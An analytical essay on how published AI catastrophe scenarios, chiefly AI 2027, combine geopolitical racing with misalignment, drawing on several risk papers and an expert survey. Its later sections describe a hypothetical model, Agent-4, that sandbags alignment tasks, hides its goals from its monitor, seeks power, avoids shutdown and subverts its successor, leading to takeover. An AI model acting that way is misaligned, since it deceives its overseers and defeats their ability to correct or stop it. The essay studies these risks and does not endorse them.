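# How published AI catastrophe scenarios combine racing and misalignment

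## What these scenarios are and what they assume

An AI catastrophe scenario is an ordered account, often dated month by month, of how the development of artificial intelligence could end in disaster. Many scenarios published since 2023 follow the same pattern. One company has the most capable AI, and a competitor in another country is a few months behind. The company's safety researchers notice that its newest model seems to be spoiling some of their experiments, but they cannot prove it. Withdrawing the model would delay the company by months, and its leaders believe the competitor would use that time to overtake them, so they order extra monitoring and keep using the model. The model then designs its successor, and by the time anyone has proof, nobody can switch the successor off.

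In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a decision made with a two-month lead over a rival results in an AI takeover. The two main causes of catastrophe in scenarios of this kind are competition and an AI system with goals that its makers did not intend. How these causes interact, and whether either could cause catastrophe alone, depends on the definitions of terms that writers often use loosely.

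### The terms

A *race* is competition in which each developer or state speeds up because it fears that another will reach a decisive capability first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says an actor is racing when its main motive in decisions about AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A government that scraps a testing rule because it expects a foreign laboratory to face no such rule is racing, while a firm that rushes out a cheaper chatbot to win customers is only competing.

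Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the advocates' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters. Racing gives a side the higher payoff whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this as a description of the real choice, partly because they think racing endangers the winner as well.

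The *lead* is how far the leading developer is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, two American competitors trail the leader by one month. A lead measured in months can look smaller than it is when AI speeds up research. When the Chinese project in *AI 2027* is two months behind, the leader's AI systems are improving its algorithms at 25 times the ordinary pace, so two months amount to about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

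That acceleration is an *intelligence explosion*, very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better one. For example, a model might write the code and run the experiments for its successor, which then does the same for the next model in half the time. The expected end point is *superintelligence*, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Ord allows that the gains from this loop might quickly fizzle out. If they did not, he expects the loop to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research.

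*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend. For example, if training rewards reports that look honest to an automatic grader, a model can learn to be accurate where the grader checks and to invent results where it does not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person has the harmful aim and the system may work exactly as designed.

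A *warning sign* is evidence, short of proof, that a model may be misaligned. For example, a probe that has given false alarms before might flag reasoning about deception in the model's internal activity. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses more careful terms, taken from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory signal trouble, such as resisting shutdown, and an indication is a documented case of it. The paper lists seven indicators and grades the overall situation from Level 0, where nobody has observed any, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At Level 1, the cases come only from research settings. Evidence of strategic concealment belongs at Level 4, but the worried researchers in these scenarios cannot establish concealment, so the scale can settle little in their situation.

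A *decisive strategic advantage* is a capability gap large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. A state might have one if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher at once and stop any remaining missiles. Whether AI could ever make this possible is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. But a government that fears such an advantage may race for it even if it is unattainable.

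An *AI takeover* is AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. An AI system that ran a country's weapons factories and power grid, ignored its operators and could defeat any attempt to remove it would be close to a takeover. Takeover goes further than loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. One runaway program on a rented server could meet that definition without ruling anybody. Takeover also need not mean extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, perhaps comfortably, with no real influence over where civilisation goes.

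### Scenarios, forecasts, frameworks and recommendations

The strategist Herman Kahn gave the classic account of scenarios in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967). He described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, with branching points where a critical choice sends events one way or the other. He thought scenarios were especially good for considering events together, because the analyst has to say how military, political and psychological factors affect one another, details that an abstract treatment can skip. He also conceded that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out. When critics called scenarios detached from reality, he replied that nobody should use them to make predictions.

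The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* ranks predictions and forecasts highest in confidence, projections lower and scenarios usually lowest, though a scenario still has to be likely enough to deserve busy people's attention. Scenarios also tend to come in sets, most often of three or four, so that the spread between them conveys the uncertainty.

*AI 2027* falls between the two. Its authors describe it as one of many possible futures, but they also call it their best guess and give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. At publication, they estimated that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI arrives late, that would count against their dates but barely affect their account of why people would take the risk.

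Risk frameworks classify dangers without setting out a dated sequence of events. Grey and Segerie sort dangers into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, then add "amplifiers" such as race dynamics that make all of them more likely and more severe. This implies that racing could aggravate misalignment. Examining whether it would do so in a particular situation, such as when the leader is two months ahead, the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous and the government is involved, requires something closer to a story.

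A recommendation can also take the form of a story. The *AI 2027* team followed its first scenario with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as the team's view of what should happen instead. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. The Climate Change Science Program would class this as a normative scenario, in which the writers choose a desirable outcome and then work out a path to it. The team wrote the gentler "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, which is easily mistaken for a recommendation, as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the point where the story branches. They say they do not endorse many of the choices in it.

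### How two causes combine

Competition and misalignment can appear in the same story without having much to do with each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures sometimes coincide because they share a cause. An intelligence explosion could easily be such a cause, since it would raise the stakes of a race while AI capabilities advanced faster than alignment research. Observers would then see a frantic race and a misaligned model together, but ending the race might do little to fix the misalignment.

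The two causes can interact in three ways. The first is that one may produce the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a geopolitical example in which an AI race raises tensions until an authoritarian regime launches an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Racing might also produce misalignment if a company short of time trains its model with a grader it knows is easy to fool, and ends up with a deceptive model that a slower company would have avoided.

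One cause may also make the other worse without having produced it. In this case the model would have been misaligned anyway, but fear of a rival means it is deployed sooner, in more places and with fewer people checking it. Grey and Segerie's amplifiers mostly work this way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method for assessing AI systems in which assessors likewise look for pairs of factors that amplify an existing risk, as well as pairs that together create a path to harm that neither creates alone.

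The remaining possibility is that one cause prevents recovery from the other. For example, a misaligned system could spread to data centres in two rival countries, where shutting all of them down for a week would end the problem. Neither government would go first, because each would suspect the other of planning to keep its machines running. The race would then turn an accident into a catastrophe, even though it did not create or spread the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case, in which disturbances that would be manageable separately do more damage when they coincide and weaken the capacity to respond. They do not claim that this is more likely than a single direct blow.

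The distinction affects which interventions would help. If racing produces misalignment, the remedy has to come before or during training. If racing spreads a model that was already misaligned, limits on deployment would help even while the race continues. If racing blocks recovery, a shutdown procedure that both governments had rehearsed might help more than either. Scenarios usually include more than one of these mechanisms. In the summary of AI 2027, rivalry first pushes the leader to continue despite its doubts, and the misaligned AI then cites the same rivalry to persuade people to deploy it ever more widely.

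### Six causal links

Sienicki and Sienicki say that each link in a pathway to catastrophe needs its own argument, since evidence for one link does not automatically support the rest. The pattern that combines racing and misalignment has six links.

1. *The leader believes that a rival is close.* Only the belief has to be there, and it may be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues find the story of a US–China race well established in the United States, but they think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

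2. *A narrow lead makes the leader cut safety*, which means doing less testing, alignment work or delay than it would choose if it had no rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat willingness to make this trade as part of racing. Competition does not always have that effect: Grey and Segerie observe that drug companies are under intense pressure to reach the market and still rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can reject a drug and failures bring heavy liability.

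3. *The people in charge see warning signs and override them.* A model that hid its goals perfectly would leave nothing to override, and cautious leaders might simply stop. General worry about the technology is not enough to establish this link. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That is an alarm about the whole field, and it leaves open what a company would do with suspicious results from one valuable model.

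4. *Government involvement does not restore caution.* Officials who share the company's fear of the rival have the same reason to press on. They also have options that a company lacks, including the power to negotiate with the other government, so this step needs some account of why they fail to use them.

5. *Rivals cannot restrain each other by threats.* If a trailing state could credibly threaten to wreck the leader's data centres, hurrying would gain the leader little. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over ostensibly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They add that either might take the risk if the other side were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

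6. *More time would have prevented the takeover.* Nothing in a disaster story can show this directly, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument against it: alignment researchers may need highly capable models to study, and may need them as research assistants too, in which case slowing AI down also slows alignment.

A failure at any of the first five points would interrupt this scenario, but it would not make AI safe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other routes to catastrophe may stay open when one is blocked. Critics of detailed scenarios worry instead that a story with so many parts is unlikely to come true as written.

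The claim about time, by contrast, determines whether the race belongs in the story. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer who hurries to build superintelligence has a 40% chance of ending up with an AI takeover, and one who doesn't hurry has a 10% chance. Hurrying then adds 30 percentage points to the risk. If alignment is so hard that both chances are 95%, or so easy that both are 1%, hurrying adds nothing. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would take over and someone who thinks none would should therefore agree that hurrying makes no difference to the outcome once a developer goes ahead. The pessimist still has a reason to care about the race, because without it people might decide never to build superintelligence.

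The same test applies to misalignment. A race between perfectly obedient AI systems could still end in a preventive war or in the winner dominating everyone else, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count both among the risks of racing. If a race were certain to end in one of those ways, misalignment would add nothing to the risk of catastrophe. These outcomes are good reasons to fear a race, but they don't support a scenario in which the AI itself takes control. That scenario requires the model to be misaligned in a way that a few more months or years of work would have caught or fixed.

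## Frameworks that connect racing, malicious use and rogue AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published almost two years before *AI 2027*, sorts the ways AI could lead to catastrophe into four categories. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI's help. An AI race is competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. Organisational risks are accidents that start at an AI developer, such as a leak or an unnoticed bug. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people can no longer control.

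The paper illustrates these sources with five short stories:

- A biotechnology startup shares a model with approved researchers, and within weeks the full model leaks. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus now succeeds, and millions die.
- Armies give AI systems the power to retaliate, because a new weapon leaves people too little time to respond. One system malfunctions and starts a war that is over before anyone understands its cause.
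- Companies that automate undercut those that don't, until AI systems run the economy and people no longer know how to take it back.
- A chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. Colleagues answer that competitors do much less about safety, and the officer eventually resigns. Terrorists later use the company's most capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.
- A model learns to pass its safety tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation. It drops the act once shutting it down would be too costly.

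None of the five stories shows a developer that fears a rival, sees signs of misalignment and carries on. The story of the risk officer has competitors and warnings, but the warnings are about misuse. In the last story, the model is misaligned and at first fails some of its safety tests. The company trains it until it passes, but no rival is pressuring the company to hurry.

### How each source feeds the others

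Hendrycks and colleagues connect the sources in a short discussion near the end of the paper, and make further connections along the way.

| Cause | Effect | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a race spends less on information security | Its model leaks and someone uses it maliciously | Argument that careful firms fall behind, with analogies from cars, aircraft and chemicals |
| A race, combined with a weak safety culture, leads researchers to mistake capability gains for safety gains | Less time to learn how to control AI, then loss of control | Argument: training on users' preferences makes models less toxic but also more capable |
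| Faster development | A more intense race | Assertion |
| A military race produces stronger and more autonomous weapons | Any loss of control kills more people | Argument, with analogies from a 1983 false missile alarm and the 2010 stock market "flash crash" |
| Competitors copy whichever AI systems perform best | AI systems with selfish traits spread | Argument from natural selection, with analogies from animals |
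| People deliberately release agents with dangerous goals | Rogue AI | A real but feeble attempt, ChaosGPT, in 2023 |
| Severe malicious use destabilises society | Other AI risks become more likely | Mostly assertion, with an argument about disinformation making cooperation harder |
| Governments respond to misuse with surveillance and restricted access | A regime that nobody can remove | Argument |

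The first row relies heavily on historical analogies. Ford planned the Pinto in 25 months while imports were taking its market, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing rushed out a new version of an airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and training as profits fell, and a gas leak killed thousands. Bhopal fits least well, since nobody there was trying to be first. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often competing firms stay careful.

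Hendrycks and colleagues also use past disasters to show that organisations have accidents even without a rival. The space race had largely faded when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986. Chernobyl was a state project, and so was the Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Since disasters happen both with and without competition, a few cases of each kind are weak evidence of how much competition adds to the risk.

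A hypothetical calculation better supports the claim that a military race is dangerous. Suppose leaders think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation made defeat impossible, it would be the better choice for anyone who considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. But the enemy can reason the same way. If both sides automate, neither gains much advantage and both face the added risk of extinction.

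Hendrycks and colleagues say that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They present this as their view and don't derive it from a comparison with the other three sources of risk.

### The many-risks argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar list of dangers to argue that racing is a bad bet even for a state that could align its AI. Their argument has five premises:

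1. AI poses several credible catastrophic risks, meaning events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. They name five: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what they are told.
2. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.
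3. Racing raises the risks, because it puts speed ahead of precautions.
4. Solving alignment removes only the first risk.
5. The risks persist after someone builds AGI. A government might prevent misuse for years and then fail.

So a state that wins the race with a perfectly aligned AI still faces the other four risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five risks independently has a 5% chance of happening in a race and a 2% chance otherwise. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 23% with a race and 10% without. Perfect alignment would cut the 23% only to 19%. Eliminating one of several similar risks generally leaves most of the total.

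The second premise is about independent reasons for belief, which is a weaker claim than statistical independence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that all five risks depend on large gains in AI capabilities, but reply that people who want to race assume these gains too. That seems fair, since someone who doubts that powerful AI is coming has little reason to race for it.

Statistical independence is harder to defend, because the third premise makes racing a common cause of all five risks. This doesn't weaken the argument, which compares a world with a race to one without. It matters more whether the catastrophes would tend to happen in the same circumstances. With five risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 25% if no two can happen together, but only 5% if they always do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that some may exclude each other, since learning that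 AGI is unlikely to take over might make misuse more likely. An obedient AGI would be a better tool for a tyrant. If so, the risks aren't independent, but their total is higher than if they were, which strengthens the argument.

Overlap between the categories would weaken the argument. A series of disruptions that ends in collapse might consist largely of misuse, so the list may count some disasters twice. The risks may also share a remedy, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AGI could help with the other four. They respond that preventing war or misuse also takes legislation, public deliberation and agreements between governments, which better AI can speed up only so much.

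Counting misuse as a harm to the winning state is also a problem because the category includes using AGI to dominate the world, which that state's leaders might see as the reason to win. They would still have to fear that a faction at home could seize the system.

The third premise seems the most doubtful, at least for misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a racing company to cut back on security, which makes leaks more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage secrecy, because each side wants to stop the other from copying its ideas. They consider this secrecy harmful because it prevents public scrutiny, but measures that keep out a rival's spies may keep out terrorists too. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a company is more afraid that a rival will reach the market first or steal its model.

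Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't settle what to do about a rival who is certain to race. In their payoff table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the added dangers, but standing aside while the rival races is still worth less, at 0. They take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic because restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

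### Competition as a pressure

Sienicki and Sienicki give competition a less independent role in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, which traces how a failure could start, spread and get past each barrier. Their introduction lists competitive deployment beside misalignment, misuse and organisational failure as a way for failures to begin, but they later say competition often works through other mechanisms "rather than as a separate initiating event". It can change how thoroughly a company evaluates a model, how much access it gives the model, when it deploys the model, how wide a safety margin it keeps and whether it will join others in intervening. Grey and Segerie similarly treat race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks.

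On this view, a scenario has to show how a race caused a disaster, for example by identifying the test the company skipped and explaining why that test would have caught the problem.

Sienicki and Sienicki also note that competition does not necessarily reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination between developers and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. A bank choosing between two models might pay more for the one less likely to leak its customers' data. The analysis is conceptual and assigns no probabilities, so it does not show how often competition improves safety or reduces it.

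### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantified the risk from competition using a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

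The experts assumed that governments and organisations would carry on without adding new measures against AI risks. On average, they rated "competitive dynamics" and "dangerous capabilities" as the most severe risks, tied at 3.49. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%) and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

The experts also considered a future with pragmatic safety measures. In that future, all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than a 10% chance. Competition was not among those five, so the panel seems to have thought that ordinary policy could considerably reduce the risk from it.

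The percentages are average opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as calibrated frequencies. The threshold is also low for a discussion of AI takeover. A faulty model that did $100 billion of damage to the financial system would meet it, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition requires 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

A more serious problem is that the study defines competitive dynamics as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so anyone rating the item had to accept that racing makes releases less safe. The high score shows that experts worry about the danger, but it isn't independent evidence of that link.

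The scores also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If a company had rushed the model's release, an expert might reasonably have counted the deaths under competition as well. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85% or more, but the overlap means they can't be treated as independent.

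### A bioweapon attack during a race

Suppose two AI companies in rival countries are racing, and an extremist group releases an engineered virus. The race could have contributed in any of three ways.

Racing might have caused the attack. Perhaps one company, afraid of falling behind, skipped the security work that would have stopped its model from leaking, and the group could not have made the virus without that model. Both claims need evidence. To test the second, Sienicki and Sienicki would compare similar people working with and without AI assistance. They add that a better score on an information task does not show that anyone could succeed in a laboratory.

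Alternatively, the group might already have had a usable virus when the race led a company to release its model before finishing the biological safety tests. If the model then helped the group make the virus more contagious, the race would account only for the additional deaths, since many people would have died even without it. Restricting access to the model's biological abilities could have prevented those deaths even if the race had continued.

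Even if the race had nothing to do with the virus, it could still block the response. Doctors in both countries need to share genetic data and samples quickly, but each government suspects the other of having made the virus and holds information back. Delay can be dangerous because a virus can spread quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that about half of all Europeans and a quarter of Americans caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it.

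In all these versions the AI does what its users ask. For the attack to lead to an AI takeover, it has to result in a misaligned system gaining power. For example, a government with too few healthy staff might put an AI system in charge of vaccine laboratories and supply chains, despite researchers' doubts about whether it can be trusted. This would be a concrete example of the claim that malicious use makes other risks more likely. The epidemic would give the government a reason to rely on the system despite those doubts, as the foreign competitor does in *AI 2027*. Even a government with no rival might therefore make the same decision.

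## AI 2027: from a two-month lead to an AI takeover

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its founder, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander presents the project as the promised sequel to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which stopped at 2026.

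The AI 2027 team started from the present day, wrote the first few months, and then kept writing what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the result and started over many times. The final version drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team tried to pick the most likely answer to the biggest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They knew many of the details were individually unlikely. They avoided choosing the most likely event every month, because that would leave out too many surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, a story written that way would never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about two in three.

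Five supplements set out the team's forecasts of computing power, security, timelines, "takeoff" (the speed of progress from automated coding to superintelligence) and AI goals. The computing figures came early, and the team used them directly in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the text, and Lifland says these forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. None of the supplements covers how company leaders and officials make decisions, although the plot depends on a vote.

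### The theft that makes the race close

The fictional American company OpenBrain leads the race. In mid-2026 the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government starts merging its AI companies' research into one project and building a huge data centre for it. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms three times as fast as human researchers could alone.

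The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. They do little damage, because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the Pentagon is drawing up a plan to bomb Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips. Neither side launches a military attack, so the scenario relies on rivals being unable to restrain each other by threats. The security supplement supports the account of the theft and the defences against hacking, but the claim that both governments stop short of war rests on the team's judgement.

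In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%, while all American companies together have 70%. AI systems speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 25 at OpenBrain and 10 at DeepCent.

At these speeds, OpenBrain's lead has shrunk in months, but the gap in ability has grown. That gap would decide a conflict, but a pause uses up calendar time. OpenBrain could stop for two months and still be ahead if its lead were six months, but with a two-month lead it would lose its whole advantage.

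The race therefore affects events most clearly through the theft. China steals the model because it fears losing, and the leader is then right to believe that a rival is close. OpenBrain is also far ahead of other American companies, so the story has to follow only one company's decision. Lifland told AXRP that the team based this lead on early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. The field looked closer by publication, but changing the lead would have affected the whole story. A closer field might have made the race worse, since the companies would have distrusted one another as well as China.

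The speed of the intelligence explosion has the most formal support. The team estimated how long people alone would take to get from each AI milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI. For example, three years of human research at five times the usual speed would take about seven months. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human coders by March 2027, does all AI research better than people by August and becomes superintelligent in December. The team thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. Lifland considers the estimates of human-only research time the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people for such estimates.

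### How Agent-4 gets its goals

OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that describes how its models should behave. Its engineers can train a model on the Spec but cannot check whether the model has really adopted it.

The trouble starts with Agent-3, which OpenBrain first successfully trains to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training it to complete long, difficult tasks then gradually distorts those lessons. A model that gets higher scores for impressive results may come to treat a misleading phrase as honest enough. It may also start gathering information and resources because they help it to assist people. Reasoning this through each time takes computation, so training gradually removes that step, and the model goes on seeking information and resources for their own sake.

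OpenBrain trains Agent-4 much more intensively. Only a small part of the training concerns honesty, and the graders cannot tell honest answers from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, and with almost no concern for what people want. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise it, but by now Agent-4 is much more capable than Agent-3 and can make itself look good to it.

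Both models also reason in long lists of numbers instead of English, which makes their thoughts hard for people to read. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses six kinds of goal that a system like Agent-3 might acquire. One example is a small neural network that researchers trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so going to the corner earned the same rewards as finding the cheese. The network learned the wrong goal, and when the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, it went past the cheese and headed for the corner.

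Three team members estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent. The figures add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of the rules or intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded or scoring well | 50% | 5% | 20% |
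| Stand-ins for reward, or generally useful goals such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The disagreements are large, and the maze experiment shows only that this kind of mistake is possible. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Many other goals would lead to the same plot, so that isn't a serious weakness. The probability that Agent-4 would have any goal that sets it against people matters more, and the team had no model for that. Lifland told AXRP that they made Agent-4 misaligned mostly because that was the team's median view when they started. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

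Racing makes this step worse but may not be necessary for it. Kokotajlo assumes that OpenBrain spends about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing on making its models more capable. Of the 200 OpenBrain staff who know Agent-2's full abilities, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. When the government demands security clearances in May 2027, some employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their access or their jobs because officials fear they might leak. A race can lead a company to cut safety in all these ways. But a company with no rival could also reward results it cannot properly check, simply to make a more useful product. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Kokotajlo said that nobody currently decides what values such systems have, because alignment remains unsolved. OpenBrain would still have that problem without a race, though it might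 have more time to work on it.

### Circumstantial evidence

In September 2027 OpenBrain puts Agent-4 to work on its successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 is meant to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to make it serve Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 does not try to escape. Lifland reasons that an escaped AI would have far fewer chips than the company and might alert everyone to the danger, whereas one that stays can gain control of the company and then influence over the government.

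Three kinds of evidence point to the plan:

- When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Disrupting a system should normally make it worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to fail on purpose.
- Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either. But the probes also raise false alarms.
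- Researchers deliberately build misaligned models and find that OpenBrain's training does not reliably correct them, nor do its tests reliably catch them. This shows that the company could miss a scheming model without showing that Agent-4 is one.

The safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which could help design a less capable but more transparent system. Company leaders are interested, but they keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

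At this step, people see warning signs and override them. *AI 2027* cites research on similar detection methods, but the strength of the evidence is a matter of judgement. It says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch the scheming at all. In that case, a misaligned Agent-4 could build its successor whether or not China was close. Rivalry influences the decision most when the evidence is worrying but inconclusive, as it is here.

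### The committee votes

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and the power of a single company. It sets up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and OpenBrain's leaders.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious chance of AI takeover.

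Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or quickly negotiate a treaty. They regard both as extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

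The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain edits the Spec, briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique and makes a few other quick fixes. The warning signs disappear, and leaders readily conclude they have dealt with the risk. But Agent-4 still has the same goals and is now more careful to hide them.

Government involvement does not restore caution, because officials share the company's fear of China. In August, before anyone has caught Agent-4, the White House already believes that slowing down would mean a catastrophic loss. The exercises informed the team's view of how people might behave, but they do not model the vote. Kokotajlo assumes that the people in charge of a racing company will want to believe their AI is safe and "will be satisfied as long as there isn't conclusive evidence of misalignment".

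If two members had changed sides, the vote would have been 6–4 for slowing down, which is how the scenario's other ending begins.

### What the committee needed to know

The committee could doubt Agent-4 and still have reason to continue. As an invented example, suppose its members think a pause has a 60% chance of giving China the lead, and that losing the lead would be half as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose also that a scheming Agent-4 will take over if they continue, but that a pause would prevent the takeover half the time. Pausing is then the better choice only if Agent-4 is more than 60% likely to be scheming. If losing the lead would be only a tenth as bad as a takeover, the threshold falls to 12%. Two members could therefore agree about the evidence but vote differently because they disagree about how bad losing the lead would be.

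Proof that Agent-4 was scheming would probably have changed the committee's vote. In the other ending, investigators get that proof by cutting Agent-4's copies off from one another and questioning them separately until their lies conflict. Even without that proof, knowing that such a test existed and would take only weeks might have been enough to change the vote.

The committee also needed to know whether the chief executive's compromise of more training and monitoring would work. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models had already shown that OpenBrain's training and monitoring were unreliable. Doing more would make sense only if the new methods were much better, and the committee had little reason to think they were. Its members could have rejected the compromise without being sure that Agent-4 was misaligned.

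Finally, the committee needed to know whether China would agree to stop. American diplomats had dismissed China's interest in an arms control treaty in August, and China had joined the calls for a pause in October. The committee rejected a treaty as unrealistic, but a few weeks after the vote China offered major concessions, and a treaty became a real possibility.

Evidence that DeepCent's AI was also misaligned would have weakened the case for the US pausing alone, because China might then have built the AI that takes over. But it would have given both governments a much stronger reason to pause together.

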